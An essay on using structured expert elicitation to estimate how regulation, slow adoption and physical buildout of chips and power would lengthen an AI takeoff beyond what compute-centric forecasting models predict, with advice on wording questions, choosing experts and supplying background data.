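# Using structured expert elicitation to estimate how much real-world frictions would slow an AI takeoff

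## What AI takeoff models leave out and what experts can add

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a modest share of valuable work to automating nearly all of it and surpassing humans. Several research groups have built quantitative models of how long this might take, based on trends in computing power, algorithms and investment. Their central estimates are typically a few years. But the models mostly estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work. For the systems to actually do it, governments have to allow them, organisations have to adapt to them, and somebody has to build the chips and power stations they need.

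A friction is anything outside AI capability itself that delays or dampens its effects. Frictions fall into three classes:

- **Regulation.** A law that only a human may sit as a judge keeps that job in human hands however good the software becomes.
- **Slow adoption.** An insurer could in principle hand its claims department to AI tomorrow and still need two years to clean up its records, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its auditors.
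- **Physical buildout.** A semiconductor factory takes about three years to build, so chipmakers cannot meet a sudden demand for more AI workers at once.

These categories overlap. A data centre waiting for a permit to connect to the grid is delayed by both regulation and buildout, so an analyst has to take care to count the wait only once.

A frictionless forecast allows little or no time for real-world delays. It gives a rough idea of how fast the technology would allow change to happen, but readers can mistake it for a forecast of when the economy will change. Estimating that date requires putting numbers on the missing delays. One way to do this is structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining probability judgments from several experts and combining them.

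### What three takeoff models compute

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2023, is by now history as a forecast, but later modellers have reused much of its structure. Davidson asks how many years separate AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks (by their economic value in 2020) from AI that could readily automate all of them. He begins with a distance. On his best guess, AI for the full set of tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI for the first fifth, where effective compute means computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He then simulates how quickly developers cover that distance, using the fact that the growth rates of three inputs add up:

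growth of effective compute = growth of software quality + growth of computation per dollar + growth of spending on the largest training run

A 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to cross at growth of about threefold a year. Davidson lets AI speed up research and the economy, and runs thousands of simulations with randomly drawn values for his uncertain inputs. The median (middle) time then drops to 2.9 years, with one simulation in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5.

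The deployment assumption comes from how Davidson defines "readily". A task counts if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. This allows for up to a year of adjustment, but it concerns what organisations could do, so a task would count even if none of them had yet made the changes. Davidson lists the lag between developing and deploying AI among the things his model ignores.

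Slow adoption would hold back the growth of AI capability as well as its use, so ignoring that lag affects more than the last step of a takeoff model. Davidson's best-guess takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone, but about 5 once AI does part of the research and a growing economy pays for more of it. Takeoff is seven years shorter only if laboratories, chip designers and other firms put each new system to work promptly. Slow adoption would probably have less effect inside AI laboratories than elsewhere.

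*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, includes more economics. It links three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into a share of labour tasks that AI performs, and the third turns this automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. GATE then projects output, investment and automation over time. A single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the value of consumption, which leaves out a good deal of friction, such as lobbying against competitors and contracts delayed by annual budgets. GATE handles buildout better, because expanding the stock of chips or other capital costs disproportionately more the faster it happens, and users can switch on optional components or cap the largest training runs. However, Epoch AI leaves rules that protect particular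 occupations, such as lawyers and judges, to future versions. It also warns that electricity supply and chip-making capacity could limit growth in ways that these adjustment costs do not fully capture.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is narrower and covers the automation of software research at a leading AI company. It extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, to an Automated Coder that could replace the company's whole coding staff. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has the "research taste" to choose experiments and learn from them as well as the best human can, and the last is superintelligence. The model's inputs include some buildout friction, because growth in computing power slows as chip production, energy and investment run into limits. The model leaves out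 adoption by hospitals or banks, and the group says it does not model automation of the general economy.

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's forecast dates allowed for government intervention, such as a licensing law. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. From then on, their forecasts assumed that things would go as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) applied a similar condition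 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

This seems the right choice for a model of capability, but it means that anyone who wants to know what will happen, including any slowdowns, needs another source for that part.

### Adjusting a forecast by eye

At present that part usually comes from the modeller's own judgment. Davidson "eye-ball adjusted" his simulation results to reach his own estimate of takeoff length. His median hardly changed, from 2.9 to 3 years, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 to 20 years and his 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3. He made these adjustments mainly because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, which would shorten takeoff, and various lags in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

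It is impossible to work out from the published figures how many years the lags added, because Davidson gives one adjusted distribution and no separate number for either correction. The steady median could mean that lags hardly matter, or just as easily that they matter a great deal and the sudden jumps cancelled them out. Davidson describes his probabilities as still "massively in flux" and does not present them as measurements.

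Lifland made a similar correction in December 2025, when he moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, though his reasons were unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data rather than friction. He defends relying on his judgment by pointing to the group's previous model, which put a closely related milestone in December 2028. His own intuition was 2030, and he now thinks that was closer to correct. This is some reason to take an experienced forecaster's intuitions seriously, but it would be a stronger one if he had compared his with an actual event rather than with his own later opinion.

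Brendan Halstead's correction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is easier to inspect, and anybody can rerun it with other numbers. He sets a maximum length for each simulated period between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The maximum is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. These caps stand in for AI's help with chip research and production, which the model omits. With 25% probability he also imposes a minimum of six months, in case the real process contains bottlenecks that an idealised model misses. Halstead explains why he includes a minimum but not why he chose six months or 25%, and a critic who preferred eighteen months would have no better support.

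In each case, an outsider cannot check whether the author judges delays well, because nobody has tested the author on delays. The outsider also cannot tell whether a utility engineer or a hospital administrator would have given a similar estimate. And when circumstances change, say because a legislature passes a strict licensing law, the author has no separate figure for regulation to revise and can only re-estimate the whole distribution by intuition.

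### Why data do not settle the matter

Nobody has yet watched an economy respond, from start to finish, to AI that can do most remote work, so there is no record of how long real-world frictions would delay a takeoff. There are records of related delays. Grid operators track how long new connections take, legislatures track how long bills take, and economic historians have studied how long electricity and computers took to spread. These records are valuable and rule out many implausible estimates.

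A historical estimate therefore depends on which technology one compares AI to. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, whereas smartphones reached most Americans within about ten years. Like smartphones, AI arrives over networks people already have, but like electric motors, it delivers its full benefit only after firms redesign their work. More data about motors and phones would make both comparisons more precise, but deciding which fits better would still take judgment.

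Figures on current AI use have a different weakness, which is that they describe how firms adopt today's systems, while the question concerns more capable ones. More capable systems offer a greater reward for adoption, which should shorten the delay, but they also threaten more jobs, which may lead to more restrictive laws. AI may even speed up the permitting and construction that its own expansion depends on. The takeoff models also lack evidence, though less severely. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is very limited empirical evidence for setting many of the key parameters in *GATE* and similar models.

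### Asking experts in a structured way

If judgment is unavoidable, it can at least come from several people, in a form that others can examine. Surveying experts is not enough to achieve this. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, says that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, the 69-year gap looks like an expert estimate of friction.

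The years between the two median forecasts probably don't measure the delay that real-world frictions would cause. The AI Futures Project describes the later milestone as all human occupations becoming "fully automatable", which, like the earlier milestone, concerns what machines could do. Survey answers also depend on how the question is framed. Asking for the probability of a milestone by a given year produces different results from asking for the year that matches a given probability, and Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at ten to fifteen years for the same definition. Nobody asked respondents about the delay, so subtracting one median from the other cannot yield it.

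In a structured elicitation, experts estimate the delay directly and give their answers as quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. For example, an expert might be asked how many years will pass between AI being able to do most remote work and AI doing half of it in the United States. She might give 2 years as her 5% quantile, 8 years as her 50% quantile and 30 years as her 95% quantile. This means she sees a 5% chance that the delay will be shorter than 2 years, a 50% chance that it will be shorter than 8, and a 5% chance that it will exceed 30. If she had only said "about eight years", an analyst wouldn't know that she considered a 30-year delay possible.

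How much to trust such numbers depends partly on the expert's calibration, meaning how closely her stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose the same expert gives 5% and 95% quantiles for twenty quantities whose true values later become known. If she is well calibrated, about eighteen of those values should fall between her two figures. If only ten do, her ranges are too narrow, and the analyst has reason to suspect that her range for remote work is too narrow as well. The remote-work question is a target question, whose answer the study needs and nobody yet knows. The other twenty are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will, but the expert does not.

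Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasting of artificial general intelligence lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. Frictions are a little easier, because analysts can ask experts similar questions whose answers can be checked, such as how many months a particular power plant waited for its permit, or what share of American firms will report using AI in the next official survey. Experts who do well on these questions could still be wrong about an economy that AI has already changed, but their judgment will have had some test, unlike the adjustments made by eye.

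Three methods organise this kind of questioning. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over one or more further rounds. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts' answers according to how well each expert did on the seed questions. In a forecasting tournament, a larger group submits probabilities and updates them as news arrives, and the organisers score everyone once the outcomes are known.

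## Writing friction questions that experts can answer

Every elicitation method needs questions that all the experts interpret in the same way. If a lawyer and a power engineer are asked "How much will regulation slow AI?", the lawyer may think of licensing laws in the United States while the engineer thinks of building permits worldwide. The average of their answers would not be an estimate of either effect.

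*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that its experts disagreed about what counts as a policy action, which could have influenced their answers. The experts also wanted a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", because the form offered only "very low confidence". A friction questionnaire covers law, management and engineering, so it needs such a box even more.

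Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has a simple check on wording called the "clairvoyance test." As *‘Operationalizable’ questions* describes it, the writer imagines handing the question to a clairvoyant and considers whether that person could give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would first need to know whether decline meant a smaller share of world output, fewer allies or a lost war. "How much will regulation slow AI?" also fails, because almost every word in it needs a definition.

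### A precisely defined event

The organisers of a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* wanted to know whether the US government would lead the project that produces the first very advanced AI. Because "very advanced" is vague, they defined it as AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms and architectures go ten times as fast, and called this AIR-10.

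The organisers also described an experiment to settle whether a system qualifies. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, others would work for one week with the candidate system, and judges would rate the results without knowing which teams had used the system. Since nobody may ever run this experiment, they added a fallback in which a panel of experts familiar with the system would decide from whatever data existed on the pace of research before and after its arrival.

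They defined the question's other terms just as carefully. An AI system counts as American if its main decision-makers are American or an American entity owns the intellectual property, even if the data centres are abroad. A project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop development and acquires the final model. The power to halt a company's training run is not enough by itself, and neither is a law requiring the company to hand over a copy.

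Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy took part. On average, they gave a 34% probability that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, assuming someone in the United States developed it by the end of 2035. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

Sending participants careful definitions in advance did not prevent every misunderstanding. The organisers also asked how likely it was that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project, assuming that a government-led project succeeded. Several participants at first overlooked this assumption, which made their early answers invalid. Repeating the assumption right beside the answer box would probably help. Precise definitions also risk focusing a question on the wrong event. Several participants thought the government might care more about later and more capable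 systems than about AIR-10.

Participants also gave ranges around their probabilities, which ran on average from 11% to 61%. It is odd to ask for a range around the probability of a one-off event, so the organisers explained it as the range in which a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster's answer would fall. Nobody can observe that answer, so the ranges can't be checked. Questions about durations avoid this problem because the actual number of years will fall either inside an expert's range or outside it.

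### Choosing the events, the place, the unit and the state of AI

A friction question should measure delay from the event that the takeoff model dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products and workflows, and eventually it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Takeoff models usually date the first stage. If the analyst instead measures delay from public release, neither the forecast nor the estimated delay will include any months in which the company or a government holds the system back.

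Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can always establish broad, real-world capability, so the question needs a panel to judge unclear cases, as AIR-10 did. It also needs a limit on what the AI system costs to run. A system that did an accountant's job for a million dollars a day would technically qualify as capable, and experts who imagined such a system would add years to their estimates to allow for the price to fall.

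"Widespread adoption" is too vague to define the ending event. The analyst has to say what share of the work AI must do, how to weigh one task against another, and how much human help to allow. A lawyer who corrects every contract AI drafts, for example, is still doing part of the work. Weights matter because AI may multiply the volume of cheap tasks. If it writes a thousand advertisements for every one a copywriter used to write, a simple count of finished tasks could show AI doing most of the country's work while most employees carried on as before. Weighting each task by the hours people spent on it in a fixed year prevents this.

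The two events can happen in different places. The capability may appear first in any country and could still affect American employers. The ending event should be defined by the employer's location rather than the data centre's, since an AI system running in Norway can process claims for an insurer in Ohio.

Experts can answer in years between two events, the share of work that AI does by a certain date, or a growth rate. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares et al., 2021) compares sixteen sets of guidelines and recommends asking about quantities that fit the model's parameters and that experts could observe directly. Years suit a model that produces a date and needs a lag to add to it. Shares suit experts who know the official statistics on technology use.

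Bojke and colleagues advise against asking experts directly for ratios or other complex parameters, so it is better to calculate growth rates from answers to simpler questions. An analyst could ask how many gigawatts of data-centre capacity will be running after three years, and work out the annual growth from the answer. This advice is sensible but rests mostly on experience, as Bojke and colleagues found little experimental evidence for almost any of the choices that elicitation guidelines recommend.

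Whatever unit a question uses, experts can confuse variation between cases with uncertainty about the answer. A specialist in hospital software may know that the fastest hospitals adopt a new system within a year and the slowest take fifteen. If the analyst asks her when half of all hospitals will have adopted it, her 5% and 95% quantiles should cover only her uncertainty about that date, which may range from four to nine years.

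Experts also need to know what AI can do throughout the delay. An expert who assumes AI stays at its starting level will expect slower adoption than one who assumes it improves every month. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI would help deploy itself, which would shorten the gap between stages. If experts each rely on their own forecast of AI progress, the analyst cannot tell whether they disagree about friction or about AI, so it is better to give them all the takeoff model's path of AI capability.

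The year of the starting event also matters. Four of the eleven workshop participants pointed out that if AIR-10 arrived within the next several years, a slow-moving government would be less likely to have a project ready in time. But tying every date to the calendar is risky. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, Barons and Aspinall (2019) asked ten specialists in July 2018 how much prices would change by June 2020, assuming that Britain left the European Union on 29 March 2019. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so the forecast period included only five months after departure instead of the intended fourteen. An analyst can avoid this problem by stating roughly when the starting event occurs and counting all later dates from it.

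### Three vague questions rewritten

The rewritten questions below all count from the same starting event, the arrival of AI that can do most remote work.

| Vague question | Answerable question |
|---|---|
| How much will regulation slow AI? | How many years after the starting event will it first be legal, in states with at least half of the US population, for an AI system to renew a routine prescription without a licensed person's approval? |
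| How quickly will companies adopt AI? | Of the motor insurance claims that US insurers close in the third full calendar year after the starting event, what percentage will AI settle without anybody at the insurer opening the file? |
| Will shortages of chips and power hold AI back? | How many gigawatts of electrical capacity will US data centres have in operation three years after the starting event, according to a statistical source that the analyst names in advance? |

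Each rewritten question is narrower than the original. Repeat prescriptions are a tiny part of remote work, so a study of regulation would need similar questions about several large occupations. A low figure in answer to the data-centre question could mean either that owners could not get power or that they did not want more. A second question, about how many months new data centres wait for a grid connection, would help distinguish these explanations.

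An expert who answers "30" to the insurance question might mean a 30% chance that AI will be settling claims by then, rather than 30% of claims. Printing "percent of claims" beside the box and asking for three quantiles instead of one number makes this misreading less likely.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach, also recommends wording questions in the expert's own language and asking about quantities that are both observable and familiar to the expert. For example, an insurance manager may know exactly how many claims her department closes without review but never have thought about "the automation of cognitive labour".

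### The running example

Here is the remote-work question in full. It is invented for illustration, and the year 2030 is an assumption rather than a forecast.

> Assume that in 2030 an AI system first becomes able to do at least 80% of remote work. How many years later will AI first do at least half of the remote work in the United States?

The experts would receive these definitions with it:

- Remote work means the tasks that people did for US employers in 2025 using only a computer and a telephone. Each task counts in proportion to the hours people spent on it that year.
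- AI is able to do a task if judges who do not know who did the work rate it at least as highly as a typical professional's, and if it costs no more than that professional's pay. The system may be in any country and need not be on sale.
- AI does a task once it handles most cases of that task for US employers, with people spending less than a tenth as long on each of those cases as they did in 2025.
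- AI goes on improving after the starting event. Within a further year it can do all remote work at least as well as the best specialists.
- If official statistics do not settle a date, a panel of five labour economists decides it from a random sample of tasks.

AI might already do half of the work before it is able to do 80% of it, in which case the delay is zero.

A clairvoyant might still hesitate over the question, because it doesn't say how to treat a task that nobody needs any longer or people who work for themselves. It is hard to foresee every such gap, and Bojke and colleagues found that all the guidelines recommend trying the questions out on a few people first. Barons and Aspinall discussed the wording with their experts, who then clarified and revised several of the target questions themselves. For the running example, two or three trial respondents could explain aloud what they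 had assumed, and the analyst could rewrite whatever they understood differently.

### Why not ask for the delay compared with no friction

If experts were asked how much longer the change will take than it would without friction, no outcome could show whether their answers were right, because nobody will ever observe an economy without laws, habits or construction times. Each expert would also have to decide what a frictionless economy is. One might remove licensing laws but keep the time it takes to retrain managers, while another might remove both.

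In the running example, both ends of the delay are observable. To learn which steps take the most time, the analyst can split the delay at other events that leave a record. For an insurer's claims department, these could be the days when AI can first settle claims, the state regulator allows it to do so unsupervised, the insurer signs a contract, and half of all claims go through the new system. A specialist in insurance law can estimate the wait for permission, and an operations manager can estimate the time from contract to full use. Breaking a quantity into smaller, more observable ones is another of the few practices that Bojke and colleagues found the guidelines agree on.

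These intervals show when things happen but do not fully explain why. If the insurer cleans up its records while it waits for permission, abolishing the permission rule would save less than the whole wait, because the records would still need cleaning. For the same reason, adding up overlapping delays would overstate the total.

Splitting a question into parts also lets researchers check whether each expert's answers are consistent. The government-role workshop divided a government-led project into five mutually exclusive forms. On average, participants gave a probability of 14% to a consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalisation and 3% to legal compulsion of a company. For seven of the eleven participants, the five probabilities added up exactly to their overall probability of a government-led project. Three were off by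 one percentage point, and one was off by eight.

Durations allow only a looser check, because the medians of successive intervals usually do not add up exactly to the median of the total, even when the intervals do not overlap. But an expert who gives a total of five years and successive intervals of four, six and three has probably misunderstood something.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

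An expert who answers "How long will the delay be if Congress passes a strict licensing law?" is making a conditional forecast, which assumes that a stated event or scenario has occurred. It is usually a mistake to treat the difference between this forecast and one for a world without the law as the law's effect, because worlds with strict regulation differ from other worlds in other ways too.

In the government-role workshop, for example, five of the eleven participants thought the government would be more likely to compel a company to build AIR-10 if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. So if AI advanced faster in worlds with compulsion than in worlds without it, the cause might be the rivalry rather than the compulsion.

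A small invented calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of a serious AI accident. She expects a strict law with 80% probability after an accident and 20% otherwise. She also believes that the law adds exactly two years to the delay in either case:

| | Delay without the law | Delay with the law |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | 5 years | 7 years |
| Accident | 10 years | 12 years |

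An accident has happened in most of the worlds where the law passes, but in few of the others. Her average delay is therefore 9.9 years if the law passes and 5.4 years if it does not. This 4.5-year gap is more than twice the law's actual effect because it also includes the effect of the accident, which frightened both legislators and customers.

Someone who wants to know what will happen needs the two conditional forecasts. Weighted by her 35% overall probability that the law passes, they give an average delay of about seven years. A legislator deciding how to vote needs the law's two-year effect. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers learn little from an unconditional forecast about what their choices would change. That is a good reason to ask them, but the answers support a decision only if the law's effect is separated from the other differences between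 the worlds with and without it.

One way to do this is to ask experts for the delay in all four cells of the table. Another is to describe a single world up to the day of the vote, then have the bill pass by one vote in one branch and fail by one vote in the other, so that both branches share the same history. In either case, the analyst can't observe the effect itself, because only one branch will happen, but can check the forecast for that branch.

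Barons and Aspinall's study falls between a forecast and an estimate of an effect. They asked experts to estimate the same food prices in two scenarios, one where a deal kept trading arrangements broadly similar and one where Britain left the EU without a deal. The median rise in the cost of a standard food basket was 6.1% with a deal and 22.5% without one. But they told the experts to assume current exchange rates. A plain conditional forecast would have included the probable fall in the pound after a no-deal departure, which would have made imported food more expensive.

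Experts can answer questions about only a limited number of scenarios, so the analyst has to choose the ones that matter most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues left this choice to the experts. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, generalists with a verified record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The interviews yielded 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about the risks of AI. Researchers studying friction could likewise ask experts which event would most change their estimate of the delay.

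### Asking about "never" first

Some experts may think that AI will never do half of US remote work, perhaps because Congress reserves much of it for people or because customers insist on dealing with people. An expert who gives this a 10% chance cannot truthfully give a 95% quantile for the number of years until AI does half the work, because she sees only a 90% chance that it ever will. If she has to enter a number, she may write 100, and the analyst will not know whether she meant a century or never.

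The solution is to ask for the probability of "never" before asking for any duration. As nobody could confirm "never", the question needs a time limit:

1. What is the probability that AI will still not do half of the work 50 years after the starting event?
2. What is the probability that AI already does half of the work when the starting event occurs?
3. If neither is the case, how many years will the delay last? Give your 5% quantile, then your 95% quantile, then your 50% quantile.

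Bojke and colleagues report a suggestion that experts who give a whole range in one step focus on too few possibilities. This is a reason to ask for each quantile separately, though they describe the support for such advice as generally anecdotal.

Suppose the earlier expert's 2, 8 and 30 years are her answers to the third question, and that she put the probability of "never" at 10% and of "already" at zero. The probability she assigns to a delay longer than 30 years is then 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5%. Without the first question, the analyst would have recorded 5%. Her overall median is also above 8 years, because 8 is the median only for cases in which the change happens within 50 years.

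### Stating which delays the model already contains

An expert who does not know how a takeoff model works may count a delay that the model already includes. What the analyst should explain depends on the model.

Davidson's compute-centric model counts a task as one AI could "readily" do if the necessary workflow changes would take no more than a year. The model does not include a delay for making those changes, so experts should include that time in their estimates. They should not assume a system that needs five years of special engineering, because such a system would not yet meet the model's definition.

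In the AI Futures Model, limits on computing power delay the arrival of a given capability. Questions should measure time from when the capability arrives, so that experts' answers don't include that delay. Experts should still count any later shortage of chips or electricity that limits how much AI employers can use.

*GATE* is harder to handle because its extra costs for rapid chip expansion still apply after the starting event. The analyst could tell experts to ignore chip shortages, but then they would again be estimating delays in an imaginary economy. It is usually better to let them estimate the whole delay and then remove the overlapping cost from the model. For the running example, the note to experts could read: "Count all the time between the two events, whatever causes it, including shortages of chips and power. Do not add any time for developing the AI itself."

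## Choosing experts, background data and test questions

No single expert knows about everything that could lengthen the delay in the running example. An engineer who plans grid connections knows how long new data centres wait for electricity, but may not know how long a state medical board takes to change a rule.

### Who knows about which delay

A panel needs people who know each class of friction from their own work:

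| Friction | Experts | A question they deal with at work |
|---|---|---|
| Physical buildout | Grid engineers, managers who have built chip plants or data centres | How long after the order does a large transformer arrive? |
| Regulation | Former regulators, administrative lawyers, legislative staff | How long does an agency take to finish a rule it has proposed? |
| Slow adoption | Economists who study how technologies spread, operations managers | How long after signing a contract does a hospital use new software in every department? |

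Within each row, it helps to look for people who regularly find out whether their estimates were right. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, notes that weather forecasters appear particularly well calibrated, and that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback on their predictions and what kind. A permit officer who has followed hundreds of applications to a decision is therefore probably a better choice than a professor who has written about permits but never had to predict a decision.

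AI researchers alone would make a poor panel. They know most about what AI systems can do, but every expert already gets that information from the remote-work question. Their workplaces are also unusual. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns of availability bias, in which recent or easily remembered experiences sway an estimate. A researcher whose team adopted a coding agent within a week may find it hard to imagine a bank needing three years to do the same.

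Specialists may also be optimistic about their own field. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasting in health technology, describes Tichy's analysis of large German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat less knowledgeable. But the review also reports that expertise improves accuracy, so this optimism is a reason to mix kinds and levels of expertise rather than to avoid specialists.

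One or two AI researchers are still worth including, because they can explain what the AI in the scenario could do and point out where it would shorten a step that the other experts take for granted, such as preparing a permit application. A few generalist forecasters could also help. The COVID-19 study mentions practised amateurs on the forecasting site Metaculus who appear to have outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several questions. Generalists won't know how a utility schedules its work, but they are used to asking how often similar projects ran late.

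### Selection bias and conflicts of interest

*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which argues for forecasting from historical data instead of opinion, lists common information, herding and vested interest as sources of bias in expert judgment.

Many experts in this field have vested interests. A data-centre developer raising money wants investors to believe that power will arrive soon. A transformer maker may get earlier orders if customers fear a long wait, and an official of a lawyers' association has reasons to expect that courts will keep requiring lawyers. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the knowledgeable people, so it is more practical to have experts declare their interests, to recruit people whose interests conflict, and to publish the answers by group so that readers can see whether developers and utilities disagree.

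Selection bias is harder to notice because it comes from people who never take part. Someone who finds it absurd that AI could do 80% of remote work in 2030 will probably decline the invitation, which leaves a panel of people who already expect rapid change. An analyst who recruits speakers from industry conferences will also hear mostly from managers whose AI projects succeeded, because those whose projects failed are less likely to give talks about them. It would help to draw names at random from a membership list, such as one for hospital operations managers. Asking everyone who declines for a single rough estimate would also help, by showing whether their estimates differ from the panel's.

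When experts rely on the same information, a panel can provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. In the second quarter of 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveyed waiting times for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power plants, transmission lines and users. Both Power Magazine and National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* repeat its average of 128 weeks for power transformers. If two engineers each read a different one of these articles, they would both be relying on the same survey. An analyst can discover this by asking experts to write down their reasons, which the environmental health study also recommends.

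### Background data on buildout

The experts should receive a dossier of background data before answering the target questions, so that they disagree about the future rather than current facts. For each figure, the dossier should state which events mark the start and end of the period measured.

The wait for a grid connection shows why. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), US power plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years since joining the queue, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Most of these plants therefore applied around 2021, under older rules. The median also excludes projects that are still waiting or have withdrawn, and 1,319 withdrew in the same six months. Many of the withdrawals were administrative. PJM, a large regional grid operator, removed 353 projects from its old queue after telling developers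 to reapply under a new process. If a statistician measures a project's wait from the date it reapplied, the wait will look shorter than it was.

Those figures are for power plants, not the data centres that AI needs. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites an average US wait of four years for power, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the data centre's shell. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years. Both could be true if developers arrange power long before clearing the land, or generate it on site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, so the range is wide even for construction alone.

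The average wait for an electrical transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, reports a wait of 143 weeks in the 2025 survey for the units that connect power plants to the transmission system. By May 2026, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) put the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. This doesn't necessarily mean that waits have fallen, because the two consultancies may have sampled different equipment.

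Experts also have to judge whether these delays will grow or shrink. Boucher and colleagues expect the shortage of power-plant transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030, as factories expand and support for renewable energy declines. But the American Public Power Association reports a projection that US data-centre capacity will grow from about 24 gigawatts in 2026 to 110 in 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that AI companies could once rent the little computing power they needed, but now have to pay for new data centres and chip plants that take several years to build. A record of past delays could therefore understate future ones.

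### How fast factories can respond

Waiting times under today's demand may be a poor guide to what happens when the reward for building suddenly rises. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) studies this for robots. Robots matter less for remote work than for a full takeoff, which includes manual jobs, but much of the paper's evidence applies to any hardware that AI needs.

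They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. With unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months. The supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, also limits output. If every suitable reducer now produced went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

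Denain and Rivière compare annual growth in production before and after several sudden increases in demand to see how much these shocks speed it up. In this table, 2.0 would mean that output doubles each year, and the last column divides the growth figure after the shock by the one before it.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
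| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Two of the six cases fall outside it, so an expert's 5% and 95% quantiles should probably be further apart than that. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Much of the first year would go into building capacity.

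They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots. The remote-work question assumes that AI soon matches the best specialists, so experts should consider how much it could speed up factory design and management.

### Background data on adoption and regulation

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies arrived faster. Using 45 years as a starting estimate for the running example would be a mistake. The average includes many poor countries that received steamships or electricity late. It also measures how long a technology took to reach a country, whereas the remote-work question is about how long AI takes to do half of the work in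 a rich one.

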